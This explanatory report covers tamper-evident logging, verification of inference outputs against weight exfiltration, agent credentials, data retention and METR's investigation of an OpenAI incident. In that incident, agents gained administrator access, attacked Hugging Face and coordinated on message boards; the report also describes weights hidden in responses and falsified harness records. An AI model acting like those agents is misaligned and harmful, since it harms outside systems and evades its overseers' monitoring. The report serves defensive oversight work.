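### When the log stops working

If a system can't store a log entry, it has to either refuse access or allow it without a record. Refusing turns every logging failure into an outage. With a log that works 99.9% of the time, staff would lose about 8.8 hours of access a year, possibly including hours when they need access to repair the log. An attacker could also stop work by disabling the log.

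Allowing access while the log is down keeps everything running but leaves those 8.8 hours unrecorded. The hours may not be random, because a thief who can make the log fail can choose when it fails.

Whether to refuse access when the log isn't working depends on the kind of access. Staff rarely need to copy weights, and one unrecorded copy could be disastrous, so it makes sense to refuse copying until the log works again. This need not interrupt customers, because servers that have already loaded the model can keep answering. For customers' requests, a developer might save log entries in a queue on each server's disk and refuse requests only when the queue is full. Facility doors have to open in a fire even if the log isn't working.

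Engineers may still need access during an emergency. A developer can give them a special account that alerts several people and writes to a separate log when someone uses it.

A system's ability to refuse to act when parts of it fail needs testing. Jing deliberately broke parts of a system meant to refuse in such cases, for instance by making the ledger unwritable. It refused to act in 87.5% of the tests but failed to refuse in the rest.

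### Linking entries in a hash chain

An administrator can still change an entry after it has been safely stored, but a hash chain makes the change detectable. The chain relies on a hash function, *H*, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data produces an unrelated fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint.

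Each fingerprint in the chain covers the current entry, *eᵢ*, and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

The chain needs a starting value, *h₀*. The working log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS". The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Calculation | Original fingerprint | After an edit to the second entry |
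|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00, backup service copied 1,000 GB | h₁ = H(h₀, e₁) | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 09:10, engineer copied 900 GB | h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) | 2f90 | 9d33 |
| 09:30, inference service read 1,000 GB | h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) | b04a | 41a7 |
| 10:15, engineer restored a backup | h₄ = H(h₃, e₄) | e58b | 06ec |

Suppose the engineer changes 900 GB to 9 GB. An investigator who recalculates the chain gets 9d33 for the second entry, but the log still has 2f90. If the engineer replaces that fingerprint too, the third no longer matches. To make the log consistent again, she has to replace every fingerprint from the edit onwards. The investigator can then detect the edit only by comparing the last fingerprint, now 06ec, with a copy of the original, e58b, that the engineer could not change.

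If she instead deletes the fourth entry and its fingerprint, the first three entries still match their fingerprints, and the log looks like a complete log of three entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, states the general rule that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain." To catch the deletion, someone else must hold a copy of the latest fingerprint or a record of the number of entries.

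### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Checking one entry in a chain of a million means recalculating the chain, which requires access to the other entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four entries with fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the top of the tree, or root, is

H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the developer supplies two hashes, *d* and H(a, b). The investigator calculates *c* from the entry, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(a, b) and compares the answer with the root. Each doubling of the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries needs about 20. A customer can check that the log contains their own request without seeing anyone else's.

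The calculation takes little computing time. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree for 100,000 entries in 97 ms and checked a proof in about four millionths of a second.

A developer can sign the root, the number of entries and the time, and send this checkpoint to an outside witness, such as an auditor. If someone later alters an entry that the checkpoint covers, the log will no longer produce the same root. If someone deletes covered entries from the end, the log will have fewer entries than the checkpoint recorded. With hourly checkpoints, an insider can rewrite at most about an hour of entries without contradicting a checkpoint. But a checkpoint contains no entries, so the witness can show that the log changed but can't restore the original entries.

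The witness has to be independent of the developer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people still have to trust an operator that runs its own protected log. A dishonest developer could also sign two versions of its log and show one to an auditor and the other to a customer. Neither would notice unless they compared checkpoints. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a scheme in which many auditors collect receipts for entries, but at least one honest auditor has to see all of them.

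In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach published an efficient way to use trees for logs that keep growing, which lets a log's keeper prove that a newer version still contains everything in an older one. Certificate Transparency applies the idea to public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Anyone can monitor those logs, whereas a developer would probably show its access logs to only a few witnesses.

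### Keys that change

Entries written since the last checkpoint need other protection. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described forward integrity, which means that someone who breaks into a machine can't alter entries logged before the break-in without being detected. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed a logging scheme with this property at about the same time.

In a simple version, the machine and an auditor start with the same secret key, *k₁*. The machine uses it to calculate a tag for the first entry, which nobody can forge without the key. It then calculates the next key,

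k₂ = H(k₁),

and erases the old one. It repeats this after every entry. The auditor can derive every later key from *k₁* and check every tag.

An intruder who arrives before entry 500 finds *k₅₀₀*. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, the intruder can't recover *k₄₉₉* and so can't forge a tag for an altered entry 499. This works only if the machine erases old keys, including any copies in backups. The method also works well with recording before access, because the machine tags the entry for the intruder's login before the login succeeds.

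The intruder could still delete the last 20 entries and leave the tags on the others intact. Some schemes prevent this by merging all the tags into one and discarding the separate ones. The intruder can't turn the merged tag for 499 entries into a valid tag for 479. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, a fast logging system, and reports that it fully prevents such truncation. But an intruder who holds the current key can write false entries with valid tags from then on.

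### Events that never reached the log

All these methods protect what a program submitted to the log, but they can't show that it submitted every event or described each one truthfully. This is why Dai and colleagues' 28 deliberately false records all had valid hash chains. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

Dai and colleagues also tested a remedy. They kept a separate ledger of the messages between each harness and its model, then compared it with the harness's record to find messages the harness had omitted (present only in the ledger) or invented (present only in the record). In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. By the usual statistical rule for a test with no failures, the false-alarm rate for similar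 records is probably below about 3.6%.

Readers without the ledger did much worse. In a different set of 115 altered records, one AI examiner flagged 49% and panels of three people flagged 37%.

Such a ledger isn't standard. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders at five points where an agent acts, including calls to models and tools and messages to other agents. Each recorder would number its entries so that an entry lost later would leave a gap. This would work only for activity that passed through those points.

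### Separate administrators and network counters

A second record protects against an insider only if the same insider can't change both records. A developer could have its storage team run the log of file reads and its network team run the traffic counters, with neither able to edit the other's data. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. OpenAI's planned record of who changed its database would help find accidental losses, but would be weaker evidence against an administrator who controlled both the database and the record.

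Suppose a storage log records three full reads of a one-terabyte model in a day, while the network counter shows four terabytes leaving storage. About one terabyte of that traffic has no log entry, and investigators can use the counter to identify the time and connection to examine.

Small discrepancies are harder to interpret because network traffic includes addresses, repeated packets and other overhead. If the two records normally agree to within 3%, a difference of 90 gigabytes would not stand out that day. The same difference every day for a week would total 630 gigabytes. The team should therefore compare running totals too, because a steady leak accumulates over time while random errors tend to cancel out.

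*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed record for checking compliance with international agreements on AI. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would fingerprint all the data passing through. The operator would keep the data, and an outside inspector would keep the fingerprints. The inspector could later ask for the data behind any fingerprint and check whether it matched what the operator had declared.

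The inspector would not need to check everything. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, a random sample of 3,200 would include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

Optical splitters would let each side observe the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the full design, which also depends on physical monitoring to ensure that no other connection leaves the building.

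### Checking outgoing text against the model

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls an inference server and hides pieces of the model's weights in ordinary-looking responses. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the responses and extracts the pieces. A log of file reads might not reveal this theft, because the server has already loaded the weights, and a traffic counter might not either, because the server has to send text to customers anyway.

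Their defence relies on a developer being able to repeat the model's calculations. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, an honest server should pick almost all the same tokens again.

The API server, which passes messages between customers and the inference server, logs each prompt, response and seed, along with the versions of the model and code. A separate verification server randomly samples these entries and runs their text through a trusted copy of the model. It calculates which token the seed should have produced at each position and compares it with the one the customer received. The security team investigates significant differences. Because the response already exists, the verification server can process all its tokens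 at once, which is several times more efficient than generating them.

Some differences come only from rounding, which can vary with the order of the calculations. That order depends partly on how many requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, this left about 2% of tokens undetermined. Their method therefore estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick each token. It labels an unlikely token suspicious, or dangerous if the model also ranked it low among the possible choices.

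### How much the check limits a thief

Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much information an attacker could send using only tokens that the check would accept. An attacker can send one bit at a position where the check accepts two tokens, and nothing where it accepts only one. Adding this up over a response gives an upper limit on how much any hiding method could send within those tokens. The researchers did not measure how often the check catches real thieves.

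The tests covered four openly available models and 500 prompts, with responses of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited an attacker to sending less than 0.5% of the maximum amount of information. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days if it would otherwise take one day.

The time still depends on how much text the developer sends. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% figure to about 0.1 bits per token. At a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

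200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send a terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the attacker controls every response. It shows that a 200-fold slowdown may not be enough at the largest sites.

The random sample can be small if the attacker hides data in many responses. If 1% of responses contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. This holds whether the developer sends a million responses or a billion. Recognising the hidden data may require checking many more, because a single response may not differ enough from one without hidden data.

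The false-alarm rate is less clear, because it is given as below 1% in the paper's abstract but as 0.01% in its list of contributions. If each honest token independently had a 0.01% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 5% of 500-token responses would contain at least one, compared with more than 99% if the chance were 1%.

### What the check assumes about the logs

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the API server logs every message correctly. If a response left the data centre without a log entry, the verification server would have nothing to check. If the log held the text the model should have produced but the customer received different text, the check would still pass. The system that delivers the message should therefore record it, and the inference server should have no other outside connection.

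One proposal is to keep the log entries in a Merkle tree, signed with a key that exists only on the logging device. Other systems would save the fingerprints they encountered and later check that the log still contained them.

The method also requires a trustworthy verification server, seeds that the attacker can't choose, and a sample that the attacker can't predict. It doesn't detect someone who steals a disk or sends data by a route other than the model's responses. A mismatch identifies a response and, with good records, the server that produced it, but not the person responsible. Investigators can begin with that server when they look for a software fault or an intruder.

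### Later work on inference verification

A companion paper, *DiFR* (2025), uses the same kind of comparison to check whether a provider ran the model and settings it claimed. Rinberg and colleagues report that the method could detect a model compressed to four bits per weight almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output.

Recording more about each calculation can remove much of the innocent variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that many systems using Nvidia chips can reproduce their outputs exactly. This requires the developer to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. The result doesn't cover software that uses operations called floating-point atomics.

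*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. The later paper found that an alarm triggered by the first dangerous token went off on nearly every honest sequence of 250 responses.

Their alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose 10% of honest responses contain a certain kind of mismatch. The score might be multiplied by 2.8 after a response with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after one without. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is

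0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. If an attack raised the share of mismatches to half, the score would pass 200 after about 14 responses.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching that level. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest rate, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to measure that rate.

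The researchers tested the score on four models, using 1,000 sequences of 250 responses for each. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, the score detected every attack, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. When the attacker knew the seeds and leaked data at the fastest rate tested, it detected every attack on two models but almost none on the other two. Some very slow leaks went undetected on all four. The researchers think such rates could make stealing a whole model too slow, but would not prevent theft of a small secret such as a password.

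### Individual credentials for services and AI agents

If several services or agents share a credential, even a complete and unaltered log may not show which of them acted. Giving each its own credential solves this.

Suppose 20 inference servers share one token, and the log shows an unexpected read of the weights at 03:00. Any of the 20 could have made it. If each server had its own token, the entry would identify the server, and that machine's host log might show that only two of the 12 engineers with access had logged in that night.

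A developer can issue an AI agent a new credential at the start of each run. An identity server records the agent, the person it works for, the task and when the credential expires. If the agent starts other agents, each gets its own credential, linked to that of the agent that started it. An investigator can then follow the links from a log entry back to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for asking whose authority an agent used and for what task, as well as which credential it used. With such credentials, investigators of the July 2026 break-in would have had a better chance of telling apart the agents that shared a credential.

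When an agent needs a person's approval, a system the agent doesn't control should record it. In Zhao's hypothetical email case, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's name, but the authorization server had no approval covering the email. The confirmation is weaker evidence than a server record would be, because it shows only that something happened in the chat window.

An approval should also cover one exact action. Jing's system at first blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals. After Jing made each approval valid only once, it blocked all of them. Adding a check that compared a file with the approved version immediately before running it raised the share of altered or otherwise invalid actions the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

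Another agent can still steal or borrow an individual credential. A developer can tie the credential to a secret key that can't leave one machine, so that a copy won't work elsewhere. It can also make the credential expire within minutes or hours. Systems also have to refuse anonymous requests, or an agent can avoid using its own credential. The identity server needs particularly strong protection, because whoever controls it can issue credentials in anyone's name. The developer should therefore include the record of issued credentials in the checkpoints it sends to outside witnesses.

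## Deciding how long to keep records and who may check them

Even a log that nobody can alter is useless once its owner deletes it. Suppose a thief breaks in on day 0, the developer deletes log entries after 90 days, and its security team discovers the break-in on day 150. By then, the entries from the first 60 days are gone, including any that showed how the thief got in. If the team takes ten days to stop the automatic deletion, it loses another ten days of entries. It also has to ask the developer's cloud companies and customers to stop deleting their logs.

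If Google had kept network records for only 90 days, it would have deleted the entries for most of the uploads in Linwei Ding's indictment months before it searched his network history. Those uploads took place within a year of his first upload, and Google ran the search in December 2023, about 19 months after it.

### Keeping content, metadata or hashes

A developer can keep different parts of a record for different lengths of time. For an API request, the content is the prompt and the model's output. The metadata includes the account, key, time, network address and number of tokens. The developer can also keep just a hash of the content, the kind of fingerprint that hash chains use.

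| Question | Content with its metadata | Metadata only | Hashes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account sent a request at 03:00? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What did the user ask for? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the model produce this text, which the investigator already has? | Yes | Only whether the length fits | Yes, if the copy is exact |
| Did the same prompt arrive many times? | Yes | Times and lengths may suggest it | Yes |
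| Did many variations of one prompt arrive? | Yes | Times and lengths may suggest it | No |
| Has a customer altered its own copy of the text? | Yes | Only if the length changed | Yes |

Hashes can't detect variations because changing one character produces an unrelated hash. This is a serious weakness, since some attacks consist of variations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards.

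Fingerprinting small pieces of the text partly solves this. Google's cloud terms allow it to process prompts for one restricted model into "anonymized shingles". In text comparison, a shingle is usually a few consecutive words. A 20-word prompt has 18 three-word shingles, and replacing a word in the middle changes only three of them. A program comparing hashes of the shingles would find 15 matches and could recognise the two prompts as near copies without storing either one. The terms don't specify how Google makes its shingles, so its method may differ.

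Hashes don't fully protect privacy either. Someone who steals a list of them can hash a million likely prompts and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this unless the thief also gets the key.

A developer might keep content for 30 days, and metadata and hashes for two years. If it discovered an intrusion on day 150, investigators could list the accounts and network addresses for the whole period but read only the last 30 days of prompts. If they found an attack script on a victim's machine, they could use the hashes to check whether the model had produced that exact script earlier.

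### The dispute over retention

Customers have good reasons to want their content deleted quickly. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies in regulated industries struggled to use models that came with data retention. Some handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. A company that lets another supplier store its data may also have to notify its own customers and change its contracts.

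Stored prompts are also worth stealing. If traffic is steady, a thief who copies a year of prompts gets about 12 times as many as one who copies 30 days' worth.

The main argument for keeping content is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question on its own could come from a defender. Anthropic adds that thieves have used business customers' credentials, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

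Anthropic therefore began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models in June 2026. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it called this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" and expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. A company probably wouldn't take that risk unless it believed the policy was useful. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of attacks found using retained data, so outsiders can't judge how useful the policy has been.

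OpenAI disagreed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). The company accepted that serious risks may be visible only across interactions but argued that it could find them without holding readable content. Its system, Private Safety Processing, analyses related requests automatically. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in another version, on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

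Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and automated alerts go to their staff. The companies now disagree more about who should hold the content and see the alerts than about whether to keep the content.

Having customers store confidential text themselves is a sensible way to protect it, but an investigator at the AI developer then depends on the customer to provide it. A customer whose key was stolen will probably help, but one that is misusing the model has a reason to delete or edit the text. If the developer kept hashes of the content, as the inspector would in Cankaya and colleagues' proposal, it could detect edits but couldn't recover deleted text.

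A 30-day retention period is much better suited to catching misuse in progress than to reconstructing it afterwards. For the intrusion found on day 150, only the last fifth of the content would remain.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

The terms below apply to prompts and outputs sent through an API. The terms for Google's Gemini Developer API date from April and May 2026, and the others are more recent.

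| Service | Usual retention | Zero retention | Rule for the most capable or restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | With approval | OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers |
| Claude API | Deletion within 30 days | By agreement | At least 30 days for Fable and Mythos models, with temporary exceptions |
| Gemini Developer API | 55 days | With approval, for each project | No separate rule |
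| Gemini models on Google Cloud | Up to 90 days for suspicious prompts | Depends on contract and settings | Up to 30 days for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) |
| Fable, Mythos and recent OpenAI models on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | If the model's developer approves | The usual rule |

Providers usually still keep some data under "zero retention" arrangements. OpenAI's arrangement removes customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs. Some features, such as stored conversations and hosted agents, still keep data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report.

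OpenAI can replace zero retention with one of two arrangements after notifying the customer in writing. Under Private Retention, it stores encrypted content that its staff can't review unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, which is for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read that content.

Anthropic describes its default for retaining API data in two ways. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. *API and data retention* says it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. Both can be true, because deletion within 30 days includes immediate deletion. But an investigator who needs a ten-day-old prompt can't tell from these pages whether it still exists.

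Anthropic calls the exceptions Covered Models. *Covered Models* lists Fable and Mythos versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the latest of which was added on 9 November 2026. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications while Anthropic introduces customer-held storage.

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement. An investigator on day 150 may therefore find that the only surviving content from the first few months is what those systems flagged. Any misuse they didn't flag would be missing, so the investigator couldn't tell from the surviving conversations how common misuse was.

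Anthropic keeps some records of its customers' activity for much longer than the 30-day minimum for content. Its Activity Feed, which customers can read through a compliance service, goes back six years. Anthropic also logs every time a reviewer opens retained content, and it describes this log as tamper-proof.

Google's zero-retention arrangement for the Gemini Developer API removes more than OpenAI's terms describe. *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* says that Google clears network addresses and account identifiers, as well as content, before it writes the log entry. The entry therefore can't help identify a user, although Google presumably still has billing data. Without the arrangement, the retention period is 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

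By default, Google Cloud doesn't log suspicious prompts from customers who have negotiated a master agreement. These customers must still avoid certain features to get zero retention, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. For example, if a request uses Google Maps, Google stores content for 30 days, and the customer can't turn this off.

The records that exist therefore depend partly on how a customer accesses a model. Anthropic's 30-day rule also applies on other companies' clouds, but on Amazon's and Google's services the data stays in the cloud company's environment. Google requires customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. An investigator should check the terms for the specific model, platform and date before concluding that a prompt no longer exists.

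### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on logs, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

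Access to model weights generally falls outside these articles, because the logs they require record how a high-risk system operates. API records may be relevant when a company builds such a system on a general-purpose model. If a hiring tool sends CVs to a model whose developer deletes prompts after 30 days, the tool's provider has to keep its own logs to meet a six-month requirement.

For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 instead requires adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. More detail is in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its security measures for unreleased weights include a registry of every device and location that stores them, monitoring of access to those devices, and a review at least every six months of who has access. A developer may use other measures that achieve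 the same objectives. The registry would give an investigator much of the list of copies needed to search for stolen weights, but the Code doesn't set a retention period for access logs.

In the United States, NIST's catalogue calls for organisations to keep digital audit records long enough to support investigations, maintain logs for chosen entrances and exits, and keep records of visitors. Each organisation sets its own retention periods and chooses which events and doors to cover. Federal agencies have to follow the catalogue, but private developers generally do so by choice or under a contract.

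California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't require an access log. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time, but adds annual independent audits from 2028.

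A duty to report incidents is different from a duty to log access. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU Code allows five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights. These deadlines depend on the developer learning of the incident, so a company with poor logs may have fewer incidents to report than one with good logs.

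Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft of weights that hurt no one would not meet that part of the definition, but it might still be a reportable breach under the EU Code.

None of these rules appears to set a measurable level of completeness, such as a minimum share of weight reads that must be logged. A developer can therefore comply with a logging requirement without knowing how many events are missing from its log. A regulator could instead require 300 planted reads each quarter, all of which must appear in the log. If all 300 appeared, the log would probably be missing less than 1% of similar reads.

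### Who can check a record

Internal auditors are company staff who don't run the systems they check. They can inspect confidential logs throughout the year and plant test events without warning. However, they work for executives who might prefer not to learn about a gap in the logs.

External auditors are more independent but usually see less. They examine samples and test whether controls worked over a set period. To test whether a log is complete, they need to choose events from a second record and look for them in the log. If an auditor picks 60 entries at random from camera footage and finds them all in the door log, the log probably misses less than 5% of the entries the cameras recorded. The auditor can infer little about the other entries if the company picks the 60.

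An outside review can also leave out the logs. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the risk from its models automating research was low. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but it doesn't test whether the log of weight reads is complete.

Incident investigators start with a specific event and usually have little time. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, summarises METR's July 2026 list of what such investigators should be able to do. METR and a Redwood researcher then investigated OpenAI's agents, so the list can be compared with the access these investigators received.

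| What METR wanted | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

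OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant nobody could test how the model would behave in similar situations.

### The terms of METR's investigation

The two organisations agreed on seven questions on 29 July. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on the first date and that the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. These dates are sensible for studying that attack, but they excluded the agents' message boards during training, which went back to May, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

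METR also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. Readers therefore can't learn from METR's report whether OpenAI found everything or has prevented a repeat.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They couldn't search its systems directly, so they asked OpenAI's staff to retrieve data for them. The copy of the message board held about 20 million entries. METR worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual prefix. It examined the others only with an OpenAI researcher's help, and concluded that they did not look like deliberate messages. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction.

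This arrangement makes some omissions hard to detect. An investigator can test the extract they receive, but needs another record to find out what it leaves out. METR used the message board to estimate how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered, but it had no equivalent record for systems outside the agreed scope.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

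The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because METR could use it to warn readers about an important omission even if it couldn't describe what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It also disclosed that its investigators knew a difficult experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. The investigators stand by their conclusions. Readers can take the disclosed conflict of interest into account, though disclosure doesn't remove it.

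Despite these limits, METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and made staff available during a busy period. It also raised METR's limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute, which let METR analyse so much data in six days.

The best evidence for METR's view is that OpenAI extended the investigation, originally planned for two days, when METR pointed out gaps. OpenAI invited the investigators back once to ask how it had assembled the data, and again to examine a much larger set of transcripts. If OpenAI had mainly wanted a favourable report, it could have stopped after the first visit.

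But METR's return depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A developer could agree in advance that outside investigators may choose the dates, draw their own samples from the original systems and return if the data proves incomplete. It could also promise to stop deleting relevant logs as soon as it suspects an incident. Agents set up their main message board on 8 July, three weeks before METR's agreement with OpenAI. Without such a promise, if logs were kept for 30 days, entries from that day would have been due for deletion about nine days after the agreement.
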